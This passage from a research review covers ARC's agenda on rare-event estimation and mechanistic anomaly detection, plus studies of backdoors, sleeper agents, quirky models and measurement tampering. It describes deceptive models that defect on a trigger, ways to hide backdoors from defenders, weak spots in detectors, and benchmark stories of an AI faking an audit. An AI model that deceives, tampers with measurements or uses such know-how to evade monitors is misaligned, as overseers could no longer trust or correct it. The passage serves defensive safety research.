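Activation extrapolation did worse than importance sampling, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because importance sampling has to find an example of the failure, and some failures may be practically impossible to find. Their extreme case is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would therefore estimate the probability of a chosen output as zero, while treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, which is probably about right.

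The safety-relevant case is a model that misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032. To find this failure by search, someone would have to write inputs that trigger that detection. Hilton points out that changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not be enough, since a capable model could detect other details that don't fit.

He suggests randomising whatever the testers don't know, such as the president's name, so that at least a few inputs would be convincing. An estimator could then search the model for neurons that each respond to a different detail and together trigger the bad behaviour. It could combine their probabilities, as in ARC's example of three independent conditions, without finding an input that activates them all.

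The targets in Wu and Hilton's experiment were ordinary tokens that the models rarely output, not behaviours that the models had been trained to hide behind a trigger. Every target had also appeared in the ground-truth runs, so random search could find all of them given enough time. Importance sampling therefore had a good chance of working, and we can't infer from its win which approach would do better on a hidden trigger.

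QLD would probably fail on a hidden trigger too. It uses only the last layer's activations on sampled inputs. If the trigger is inactive on all 65,536 inputs, those activations may contain no sign of it, and recombining them won't help. QLD treats the sampled activations as representative, which ARC's rule for mechanistic estimators forbids. Hilton says ARC hopes for methods that use the intermediate layers much more.

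Methods that use structure can also be badly wrong. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) gives the example of counting completed Sudoku grids. There are 9!⁹ ways to fill the nine boxes correctly. Treating the 18 row and column rules as independent then gives an estimate of about 15,000 valid grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. An estimator that misses important correlations can easily be wrong by more than the whole range of probabilities in the language model experiment.

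### Training against the estimate

Training against an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Activation extrapolation doesn't correspond to any existing way of searching for bad inputs, so Wu and Hilton think it could lead to new training methods.

They didn't train their language models this way, but Wu's thesis tries the idea on a small recurrent network that performs a simple algorithmic task. The aim was to maximise the network's accuracy, which stochastic gradient descent can't do directly. Accuracy on a batch changes only when an answer flips, and a tiny change to the weights almost never flips one, so the gradient is zero. Researchers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss instead, which falls when the network gives the right answer a higher probability, even if it was already choosing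 that answer.

The accuracy over all possible inputs changes smoothly with the weights. In AlgZoo's ten-parameter network, for example, the wrong answers all lie in two thin wedges of the input space. A batch of 1,000 inputs will usually include none from either wedge, so the measured accuracy will be 100%. A formula for the size of the wedges still detects the errors and shows how to change the weights to reduce them.

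Wu's estimator follows the activations through the network to estimate its accuracy. Training against this estimate often gave a more accurate network than training on cross-entropy, and Wu calls this result the first compelling experimental case of such an estimator beating standard methods.

Wilson Wu and colleagues had less success with their distillation experiment, possibly because its goal was different. Ordinary training could follow the gradient of the quantity they cared about, whereas in the thesis it had to use a substitute. The work in the thesis also wasn't meant to remove a rare and dangerous behaviour.

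### Larger models

Methods for larger models mostly deal with randomness in how the model samples its output. Wu and Hilton's models always give the same output for the same input, but a deployed chatbot usually samples its tokens at random, so it can refuse a question a thousand times and give a harmful answer once.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a harmful output. The paper measures this probability for a small set of queries and extrapolates from the highest values to estimate the highest value in a much larger set. The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries.

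For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.002, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.017. (The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values.)

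Jones and colleagues tested this on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, with queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time, and underestimated it 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

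The method needs no access to the model's internals, and it works on models far larger than any ARC has analysed. However, it works only if unseen queries resemble those already tested. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query between testing and deployment. A model that misbehaves only from 2032 onward might have an elicitation probability of practically zero on every test query, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

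Several groups published sampling methods for larger models in 2026. Angell and colleagues asked five open models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it instead sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The saving is useful, but these probabilities are still far above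 one in a trillion. The unsafe version also has to produce the same kinds of harm as the original, so whoever builds it has to know roughly which harms to look for.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use random walks through complete responses to find rare ones and estimate their probability. They describe the field as "still in its infancy".

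*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces rare outputs, without building an unsafe model. The algorithm generates many responses at once and pauses at intervals to shift computation towards those that seem most likely to turn harmful. Suppose 5 of 100 half-finished responses look suspicious. The algorithm randomly copies and discards responses until there are 50 suspicious responses and 50 others. Each suspicious response now counts for 0.001 of the total instead of 0.01, which keeps the estimate right on average.

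The algorithm uses the model's internal activations to sort the responses into groups. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the responses are sorted, so misleading activations can add noise but not systematic error. They report that the algorithm improved on plain sampling for both small and large models. The estimate is still zero until the algorithm generates a harmful response, which may never happen with a fixed prompt that lacks the trigger.

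## Testing anomaly detection on synthetic systems

The methods described so far estimate how often a model gives some output across many inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection deals with one input at a time. Given an output that looks fine, the task is to find out whether the model produced it in the usual way.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) explains the idea with the diamond in the vault. Researchers start with trusted cases, in which the cameras show a diamond because it really is there. They look for an explanation of why the model predicts such steady pictures, for example that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose the model also predicts a picture of a diamond for a new plan, but the plan lets a robber swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture will be the same, but the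 old explanation no longer accounts for it because the atoms didn't stay where they were, so the detector should flag the plan.

Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. A mechanistic detector should instead flag inputs that the model handles in an abnormal way, even if they look ordinary, and should not flag unusual inputs that the model handles normally.

ARC hopes that anomaly detection would also catch a deceptively aligned model. During training, such a model's answers vary because its beliefs vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Once it starts to answer strategically, its answers vary for a different reason, even if the same parts of the network are involved. If the detector flags this change, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged input.

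In practice, an explanation will have many parts, and some of them may be bad. Suppose that a model predicts a "safe" reading from the vault's sensor in every training case. In 95% of the cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 4.5% a guard stops the thief, and in 0.5% the thief tampers with the sensor. Nobody has labelled the cases, but the researchers are confident that tampering accounts for less than 1% of them. ARC's rule is to consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the safe readings, and to flag a new input if any of these sets fails to account for it. The first two reasons alone cover 99.5%, so the rule flags tampering. Leaving out the guard would reduce coverage to 95.5%, so the rule doesn't flag cases where the guard stops the thief.

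But if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.4% of the training cases, the rule would flag that defence too. It would also flag any defence that never occurred in training. ARC considers this second kind of false alarm more serious, because an AI system that found a clever new way to protect the diamond would look as suspicious as one that tampered with the sensor.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

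The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the method to a much simpler world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

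In one thought experiment, scientists can see only two cells, through sensors A and B, which are 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this "A-B pattern" on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, because a glider takes 100 steps to get from A to B. They don't know about gliders, but they train a model that reproduces the readings. ARC supposes that the model works by filling a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and following the rules for 1,000 steps.

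An estimator that treats the cells as independent predicts no correlation between the sensors. A better explanation includes the roughly 0.004% chance that the starting grid contains a glider at any given place, and the fact that a glider usually meets nothing on its way. This gives a rate of about 0.004% for A-B patterns, which is still too low but 40 times the independent estimate. To test whether the explanation covers a particular A-B pattern, one checks whether the model's grid had a glider at the start and whether its path was clear.

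Both sensors may also fire by coincidence, or because of an "acorn", a small pattern that grows rapidly. Coincidences add nothing to the correlation between the sensors, so the scientists can exclude them by explaining the correlation instead of how often both fire. Acorns account for only 0.01% of the correlation in ARC's example, so if the scientists require an explanation to cover only 99.9% of it, the explanation can leave acorns out. The rule then flags any A-B pattern that an acorn causes.

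An A-B pattern caused by a glider from a glider gun, a configuration that keeps producing gliders, is this example's equivalent of the clever new defence. The glider is real, but the rule would probably flag the pattern because in the explanation gliders come from the random starting grid. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings. That would be the glider, wherever it came from, whereas two separate acts of tampering would have no such cause. ARC says it isn't sure this will work.

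A more technical problem could make the rule flag everything. Suppose one cell is alive in the new example but was rarely alive in training. Someone could restrict the glider explanation to cases in which that cell is dead. The restricted version still covers nearly all the training data but doesn't cover the new example, so the rule flags it. Every input has some rare property, so the same method would work on any of them. ARC hopes to prevent this by starting from one explanation that doesn't mention the cell and only allowing people to drop parts of it, but it hasn't defined what counts as a part.

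All of this is a thought experiment. ARC chose the frequencies for illustration, a person wrote the explanation, and ARC isn't certain that an acorn can cause an A-B pattern. The example is useful mainly because it makes the difficulties easy to see.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and normally on almost all others. Backdoors make good tests because whoever inserts one knows exactly which inputs activate it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game in which a defender tries to recognise a trigger. The game uses functions that return 0 or 1, all from some fixed class:

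1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs altogether.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which it is.

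The defender gets a complete description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. The defender also sees the input, which helps because cryptographers know how to hide a backdoor from anyone who can inspect only the model.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two equally ordinary functions that differ on a single input and use that input. Defence would also fail if the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f. Suppose that each function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could in effect remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by choosing an f that returns 1 on x* and an f* that returns 1 on another input chosen at random. Whether or not there was a backdoor, the defender would then see a function that returns 1 on a random input, together with an input on which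 it almost certainly returns 0.

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, or 1/2 if that is larger. So the defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

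When ε is 1/d or more, the attacker can restrict the inputs to d points on which every combination of answers is possible, and flip the answer on the trigger. The answers on the other points then don't reveal the original answer on the trigger.

When ε is much smaller, the defender can predict the original answer by training new functions on samples from the suspicious one. Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 inputs and learns a function from the suspicious function's answers. The chance that f and f* differ on any of these inputs is at most 20%. If they don't differ, the answers are exactly those f would have given, and the best learning methods mispredict f's answer on the trigger at most 0.05% of the time. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspicious function's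 answer. The defender loses at most about 0.15% of games here.

In general, this strategy takes exponential time. It is fast if the class is easy to learn, but for polynomial-size boolean circuits, no fast defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to give random-looking answers. The backdoored circuit contains an altered key, which gives the right answers everywhere except on the trigger, and a separate instruction to give the wrong answer there. The two circuits therefore differ on just one input. The attacker then scrambles both so that nobody can tell which key is inside, and a defender with limited time can do only negligibly better than guessing.

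Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the bits the tree checked and raise the alarm if there were too many.

Suppose that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, that ε is 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion), and that the trigger reaches a leaf after *a* checks in f and *b* checks in f*. Any input that matches the trigger on the checked bits reaches the same two leaves, where the trees disagree. At least a fraction 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs match, and this fraction can't exceed ε, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40, and at least one of *a* and *b* must be 20 or more. But in the original tree, the probability that a random input needs 20 or more checks is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. So the long path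 is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can flag any input that needs 20 or more checks and will rarely be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic, because it looks at how the tree reached its answer and never runs the tree on another input. The defence takes no longer than running the tree once, so it is much faster than learning a new tree.

One might hope to do the same for boolean formulas, by checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample. With four input bits, the original formula is x₄ AND x₃, and the backdoored one is

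(((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

This simplifies to (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃), so it differs from the original only on the input 1110. In longer versions the trigger becomes exponentially rare, but each combination of values still occurs at every gate on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. The trigger is easy to detect in the simplified form, because the long AND is almost never true. A defender might therefore have to rewrite the formula first, and nobody has a general method for that.

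The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains how far these results apply to deceptive models. In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model defects. ε should be tiny, since training would presumably remove frequent differences. The theorem for unlimited defenders is less encouraging than such a small ε makes it look, because a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training and isn't picked at random. Also, if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, training new models to check it might produce more of them. ARC concludes that the voting strategy probably wins by exploiting the flaw in the analogy.

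ARC is more hopeful about mechanistic defences, because a deceptive model must distinguish deployment from training, and a defence might detect that process directly. However, the decision-tree defence is almost ARC's only example.

### Quirky language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested anomaly detection on what it called "quirky" language models, which it had trained to answer questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer.

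EleutherAI gave each detector only easy questions with Alice's name, then tested how well it detected Bob's prompts among hard questions. The score was AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous example gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In the original experiments, a simple detector averaged 0.95.

That test was too easy, because a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character. The detector's trusted examples contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test contained the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. With a standard detector on Mistral 7B, the change made detection harder on most tasks and easier only on modular addition.

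Most of the detectors measured how far a model's internal activations were from those on the trusted examples. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, accounts for how much the trusted activations vary in each direction, so a deviation of three units is suspicious in a direction where they normally vary by one, but not where they vary by ten. Other detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced with its average. This is closer to ARC's idea because it measures what the answer depends on.

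The results varied greatly between tasks and between the two models. In this table, the average is over the methods tested, and the best score is in brackets:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

The best scores are flattering, since someone using a detector for real wouldn't know in advance which method and layer would do best.

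Llama never properly learned the quirk on some other tasks, so its results there mean little. But it did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly. EleutherAI concluded that its methods might not reliably detect anomalous behaviour of practical importance, and gave the work lower priority.

The scores depended mostly on how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob were. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the two average activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The detectors based on activations also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so trying many of them added little over trying one. For instance, the scores of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a method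 that counted features never active on trusted examples.

Attribution patching was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and it sometimes worked a little when activations were uninformative. But EleutherAI reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat those that use only activations. Combining the two kinds of method didn't help either.

The best method overall also used the unlabelled test examples, looking for directions in which they varied more than the trusted examples. It averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Using test examples this way is realistic if developers can collect many anomalies before they have to act, but not if the first anomaly could be catastrophic. Bob also has only one faulty rule per task, so his examples resemble each other. If every anomaly had a different cause, collecting more of them might not help.

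Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can raise many false alarms. If the scores of normal and anomalous examples followed Gaussian curves of equal width, it would have to flag about 18% of normal examples to catch 90% of the anomalies. At that threshold, if only one example in a million were anomalous, nearly all the flagged examples would be normal.

It is also unclear what the successful detectors detected. The best method on Mistral scored 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, and 0.96 where they differ. Where they agree, the detector may be flagging correct answers that the model reached in an abnormal way, which is what ARC wants. But the model had seen all 32 names during its own training, so its activations might only record which kind of name is in the prompt.

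### Tampered measurements

In a quirky model, the answer itself is often wrong. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a test closer to the vault problem, in which the measurements all look good and the question is why. The test uses four datasets that pair texts with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A language model learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones. Researchers must then turn the model into a detector of the real outcome without correct labels for the difficult cases.

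One collection consists of short Python programs in which a list represents a vault that initially holds a diamond. A protector and a robber then act on the vault. Each program ends by measuring the greatest shine and hardness of any object inside and checking whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are positive because the protector has put in a rock as hard as a diamond and replaced the functions that report the shine and the description. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are positive and the diamond is still there.

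The trusted set contains 5,000 programs built from 29 simple types of action, none of which can tamper with the measurements. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs that also use 76 harder types. About 40% of the untrusted programs are real positives and 10% are fake. Detectors are scored by their AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. Because there are many ways to tamper, a detector can't succeed by recognising one faulty rule, as it could with Bob.

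Another collection contains stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. In some stories, it plans to deceive the auditor, for instance with a forged copy of the bank's website. In others, it actually makes the money, but through hacking or identity theft. The detector has to detect whether the account contains the money, so one that only flags shady behaviour will make mistakes.

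Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible performance, which can be roughly estimated by training a model on the correct labels. In the vault programs, such a model can easily tell whether the diamond is there, so the hard part is finding the right distinction without labels.

The benchmark avoids one of the problems that ARC identified, which is that sometimes the diamond is safe but someone has tampered with the measurements anyway. It isn't obvious what a detector should do in these cases, since one that looks for diamonds would pass them and one that looks for tampering would flag them. Roger and colleagues leave them out of the final test because either kind of detector could be used to discourage tampering. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a deployed detector would have to deal with such cases.

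### Implanted and natural anomalies

In all these tests, researchers implanted the anomaly. Johnston and colleagues trained the quirk into their models, and Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their texts instead of training a model to tamper. An implanted anomaly may be easier to separate from normal behaviour than one that ordinary training produces. A fine-tuned model learns from thousands of examples that a certain kind of name calls for a different rule, which encourages it to represent the two contexts differently. A model that becomes deceptive without being deliberately trained to may not represent its deceptive and normal behaviour so distinctly.

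Implanted anomalies could be harder to detect than ones that arise naturally. A quirk triggered by a name needs very little computation, while a model that works out whether it is in training might leave more traces. Testing only implanted anomalies can't show which kind is harder to detect.

Detectors don't even transfer reliably from one implanted behaviour to another. Anthropic researchers found that simple probes, which test for a particular direction in a model's activations, could catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe, based on common misconceptions instead of deception, and found it much less effective on quirky models, with an average of 0.64 on Mistral. They warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

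EleutherAI also tested detection on adversarial images, without implanting anything in the model. These images contain small changes that make an image classifier give the wrong answer by exploiting patterns it learned in ordinary training. The Mahalanobis distance detected them with a score of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such attacks. The test was brief and exploratory, and did not involve deception by the model, but the results don't suggest that natural anomalies are easy to detect.

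ARC had proposed more tests of this kind in its original post. For example, a language model might write a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the model can't answer the question or because it can but is writing a character who can't. A detector given only examples of one cause should flag the other. Researchers could write many such pairs without first training a quirk into a model.

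The theory has fallen behind too. When ARC published that post, about a third of its research was on how to detect anomalies given an explanation, and another third was on defining what an explanation is. Mike Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody has turned the hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He says he can't begin to describe how the method would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

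Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on understanding why models perform well in training. That order makes sense, because recognising an abnormal reason for good performance requires first identifying the normal one. Low probability estimation is also easier to state, since every estimate can be compared with a true value. Stating a conjecture about anomaly detection would first require defining when two outputs have the same reason, which includes deciding whether a glider from a glider gun counts as normal.

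## What separates toy classes from trained frontier models

Deployed networks are trained, so ARC needs a reason to expect its results on random networks to carry over. It offers an analogy with proof by induction. A method for random networks is the base case, because every network starts with random weights. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, so the inductive step would be a rule that updates the advice after each change and keeps the estimator as accurate as before.

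ARC has part of the base case, for wide random MLPs that aren't too deep. For the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder, it has only what it calls a vision. The closest work so far, on networks with one trained layer, is unfinished. When Wu and colleagues trained a small student network on mechanistic estimates, they kept using the method for random weights, without any advice.

For induction over training steps, it also isn't enough for each update to almost preserve the estimator's accuracy, unless the errors tend to cancel out or later updates can correct them. If each update made the estimator's error only 0.001% larger, the error would be about 22,000 times larger after a million steps.

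### The structure that training adds

Cumulant propagation starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order departures from it. ARC expects training to make particular higher-order departures much more important. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 370 billion groups of six, so no estimator can track every sixth-order cumulant. But if training has made only a few of them important, the advice could list those.

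If a network trains on one example at a time, each step changes a weight matrix by the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 256 × 256 matrix, recording a step therefore takes 512 numbers instead of 65,536. The advice could store these numbers, and the estimator could treat the matrix as a random part plus a structured part. But after 128 steps, the record would be as large as the matrix itself, and real training runs are far longer. The two parts also aren't independent, because the random weights help determine every change. A workable rule would have to keep simplifying its record as it went along.

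ARC's best guess is that this simplification is a kind of compression. The advice would describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. For example, if training made the neurons in a layer come in identical pairs, cumulant propagation with K = 2 would underestimate the covariance within each pair by about 27%, because it relies on different neurons being only weakly correlated. Its estimate of a neuron's own variance had the same error until Wu and colleagues corrected it. If the advice includes this pairing, the estimator can treat each pair as one neuron and the remaining weights as random.

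Mike Winer of ARC relates this to two measures of complexity. The first, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints a string. Any strange property of a network shows up as lower complexity. For example, if only one in a thousand weight settings has the property, a program can identify a setting by its place in the list of those that have it, which saves about ten bits. But a million coin flips have a very high Kolmogorov complexity even though there is nothing to know about them except that they are random. The second measure, sophistication, counts only the structure in a string. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. If the advice specified such a set for a network's weights, the estimator could treat the choice within the set as random. This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case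 one, the kind ARC has had some success with.

Safety is another reason to want this split. Winer points out that no single neuron can be deceptive. The deception is in how the neurons interact, so someone who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong with a deceptive model. He therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are both simple and independent, so that they can't combine to produce something harmful.

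A short description of a trained model may take too long to use. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights, but only by repeating the whole training run. He suggests the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls many of ARC's thoughts on this part of the agenda half-baked.

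ARC has also found a flaw in the compression idea. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, as SHA-256 is thought to be. Suppose a model begins by applying such a function to some of its weights and uses the result in everything it does afterwards. Someone could try about a million settings of these weights and keep one for which the result begins with 20 zeros. The chosen weights would look completely random, and only the result would have visible structure. ARC says it may then want to compress the result instead of the weights, so the proposal doesn't quite work as stated. A large model computes a huge number of intermediate results, and it isn't obvious how to pick out the right ones for the advice.

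### Watching the training run

If cryptographers are right about obfuscation, an adversary could hide a network's structure even more thoroughly by scrambling the finished weights. ARC proposes to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. The method then only has to handle networks that gradient descent would produce, and it can use each network's whole training history. Winer suspects that this record and a short description of a process that would produce the network may be the same thing, but he says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

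The obvious weakness is that someone has to record the training from the start. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi imagines ARC taking a finished method to a company that no longer trains models from scratch and only adds further training to a 2024 base model, whose early training nobody recorded. Matolcsi thinks ARC accepts that this could be fatal to its plans, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model.

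It is also unclear what the record should explain. Language models train mostly on predicting the next token, and only later learn to follow instructions or carry out tasks. An explanation that the algorithm builds during the first stage would have to be general enough to convert quickly into an explanation of any behaviour that appears in the second stage. Matolcsi agrees that this is possible in theory, since the model's own abilities convert in this way, but he finds it daunting.

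### Inputs without a formula

The distribution of real inputs has no formula, unlike the input distributions in the toy classes, so ARC proposes to learn it from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically.

Winer's simplest example is a quantity that follows a Gaussian distribution with a known variance but an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and we have 1,000 samples. We want to estimate how often the quantity exceeds 3, which is 0.135% of the time. If we count the samples above 3, we will probably find one or two, and the typical error is 86% of the true value. If we instead use the samples to estimate the mean and calculate the probability from the Gaussian formula, the typical error is about 10%. Both errors shrink at the same rate as we collect more samples, so the second method keeps its advantage.

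The advantage depends on knowing that the distribution is Gaussian. If extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian, the calculated probability will be wrong however many samples we have. Winer accepts that an estimator probably needs some prior assumption about the distribution. He suggests, for example, assuming that the inputs come from a generative model with random parameters. ARC has spent very little time on such problems, although he says they now look like bounded technical questions.

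Matolcsi's post on low probability estimation gives an example in which the estimate depends on information about the world. Suppose that a model acts catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property occurs in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But untrue prompts may well tend to be unkind too, and if the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 25 million times higher. Analysing the model's weights can settle this only if the model has learned how the properties are related.

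ARC's usual answer was that an estimator only needs to know as much about the world as the model does. A deceptive model waiting for a signal must have some expectation of how often the signal occurs, and an estimator that shared this expectation could account for it. Matolcsi says he tried for a year to understand what "knowing as much as the model" means when nobody can point to an explicit belief, and that he still can't explain it. If it means an explicit belief, he doesn't see how this differs from the original problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

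In the online discussion of his *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano concedes that however good the analysis of the model becomes, ARC will still need machine learning to describe the real world, and that description has to remain accurate in new situations. ARC hopes to separate this task from the analysis of the model's reasoning, but it would still have to do both.

### Shared weights and attention

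The theorems on random MLPs rely on each layer having its own independent weights. Recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step, which changes how deviations build up. The product of two independent random weights is equally likely to be positive or negative, so over many neurons the deviations tend to cancel. If the network uses one weight twice, the product is a square, which is never negative.

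The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't solved random recurrent networks, which can in principle carry out any computation a computer can. It thinks that solving them might be major progress towards the matching sampling principle in general. ARC also argues that programs matter because a good estimator for arbitrary time-limited programs could be applied to any network by rewriting the network as a program.

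Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also reuse weights, since they apply the same matrices at every position in a text. Attention is also harder to analyze than an MLP. An MLP layer multiplies activations by fixed weights, and there are exact formulas for what this does to the cumulants. Attention calculates some of its multipliers from the input, so it multiplies activations by other activations, and the formulas for fixed weights no longer apply. Even the base case of the induction, which is random transformers, is still missing. ARC lists it as an open problem, and Winer suggests that academics could take it on.

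### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and wrote in the announcement that the plan rests mainly on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that explaining what a neural network does is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place.

Christiano thinks the bet that explanations exist is very likely correct. A simulation of billiard balls might show more of them at one end of the table than expected, or a search algorithm might solve 99% of random logic problems instead of the expected 1%. In essentially every such case, he says, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment. Machine learning is the exception, because people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem but can't predict the rate by analysing the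 model. Christiano believes that neural networks are just more complex than the systems people already understand, not different in kind.

He considers the bet on finding explanations much riskier and puts its odds at less than even. His evidence is that mathematicians have discovered and reliably explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complex ones, so perhaps it can find their explanations too. The record in mathematics may overstate the odds, though, because mathematicians choose what to work on and may mostly notice patterns of a kind that people can explain, while gradient descent doesn't select for such patterns.

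Christiano gives ARC an overall chance of about 10% to achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do the same for models trained on real data, and to use the explanations for estimates that sampling can't provide. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

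He also says that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the bet is now specific enough to test. In reply to a commenter, he added that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. At present it can't fully explain even very simple networks, and he says that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. (The same commenter claims to have software that calculates the accuracy of the unsolved 432-parameter network exactly from its weights, but has not made the code public.)

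### Matolcsi's case against the agenda

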